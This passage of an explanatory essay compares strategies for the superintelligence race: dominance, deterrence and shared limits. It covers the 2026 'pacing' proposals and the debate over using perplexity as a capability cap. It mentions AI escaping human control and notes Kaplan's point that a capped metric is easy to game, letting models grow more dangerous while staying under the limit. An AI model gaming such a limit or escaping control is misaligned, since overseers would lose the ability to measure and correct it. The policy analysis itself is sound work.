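Besides AI that escapes control, they list the dangers of misuse, a preventive attack and a gradual handover of decisions to machines. A winner would face these three even if its AI did exactly as it was told. The main reasons to doubt that an advantage would be decisive are theft, sabotage and the chance that a rival slightly behind could still defend itself.

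The last column is a trust dilemma. Its 5 is the hardest number to defend because it includes gains that countries would get only from a working agreement, and the main dispute is whether an agreement would work. Without those gains, a country gets the same payoff from racing alone as from mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think nobody can be certain of this, because a rival's choice depends partly on one's own.

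The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The ban would not apply to ordinary AI, and the statement does not explain how governments would enforce it.

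The most common objection to shared limits is that states would cheat. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from civilian AI, which makes it a better subject for arms control than AI in general. This was more plausible in December 2024 than it is now, because commercial developers build data centres on that scale and armies use the same models as office workers. Inspectors would have to find a forbidden project inside a permitted one, and they would have to search smaller sites as algorithms improved.

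There is also disagreement about enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of starting a dangerous race might be enough to make states comply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want very strong enforcement, but admit that there are few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A ban backed by that threat would resemble MAIM, except that the parties would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden and could send inspectors before attacking.

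A ban would also do harm if superintelligence could cure major diseases, because more people would die of them with each year of delay. But most businesses still make little use of the AI they have, so existing AI would still bring many gains during a ban. It is less clear how a ban would end. Scientists may never reach a consensus that superintelligence is safe, because they can't fully test something that nobody has built.

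Rendall and colleagues suggest a smaller step that doesn't depend on trust, which is to give rivals methods for keeping AI under control. Each country has a reason to do this because none benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because some safety methods also make AI more powerful, while these links don't make a bomb more powerful.

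### Proposals to pace AI in 2026

In 2026 some of the strongest calls for restraint came from employees of the companies racing to develop AI. On 28 July more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories assumed that China might take part if such tools existed, or at least that it was worth finding out whether it would.

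Amodei, who in 2024 had wanted democracies to develop AI quickly, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

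This plan assumes that America would keep its lead if it waited and China didn't. If the lead were four months, as o1's was over DeepSeek's R1, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up half to three-quarters of it, and a second wait would use up the rest. Chinese companies might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from. Still, the plan looks much safer when combined with the strict chip controls that Anthropic also supports, which is one reason Beijing may see the plan as another way for America to stay ahead.

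Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November, which The Next Web describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Chinese companies are close enough behind to matter, so they would have to join for the plan to work.

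To measure how capable a model is, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text. If a model gives the *N* words of a test document the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ as it reads, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Better models have lower scores.

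Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thinks limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous. These problems would be worse between rival governments, which would also have to agree on the test documents and keep them secret from developers.

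David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that the leading companies were trying to get rules that suited them. The charge is plausible for risk assessments and outside tests, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. It is less plausible for the waiting period, since the company with the strongest model would lose the most by waiting. The charge suits an administration that expects China to gain from any American slowdown, though it doesn't depend on any view of China.

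### Effects on repression, growth and military rivalry

None of these strategies would do much about repression as governments practise it now. The AI that police need for it would be legal under a ban on superintelligence and too ordinary to provoke sabotage. The strategies differ in how they would affect a more extreme danger, that a ruler could replace nearly all soldiers and officials with machines. A successful ban would delay this, while a successful bid for dominance would give one government the means to do it.

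| | Control at home | Economic power | Military advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | Gives the winner's leaders the strongest tools, with little outside oversight | Favours the leading country's companies, but chip controls and secrecy shrink their market | Makes coming first the main aim, and gives rivals a reason to attack |
| Deterrence | Leaves surveillance alone, and gives governments a reason to watch AI researchers | Allows commercial AI, but makes the largest data centres possible targets | Makes a bid for supremacy less attractive if the threats work. Competition in ordinary weapons continues |
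| Shared limits | Leaves surveillance alone, but delays AI that could replace most soldiers and officials | Delays gains from more advanced AI, but not from wider use of today's | Removes the hope of a decisive lead if both sides comply, and rewards a successful cheat |

The economic motive is the easiest to satisfy under shared limits. If Ding is right that most of the gains come from adoption, a country's economy could keep growing for years as it made better use of the models it already has. Investors who paid for data centres in the hope of superintelligence would lose more than the public, and would probably lobby against a ban.

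The military motive is the hardest to reconcile with shared limits, because a general who accepts a limit has to believe that the enemy has accepted it too. Generals can accept pacing more easily than a ban, since a short delay leaves them only slightly behind if the enemy cheats. But pacing does less to end the race, because a government that still hopes to win after the delay has the same reasons to race as before.
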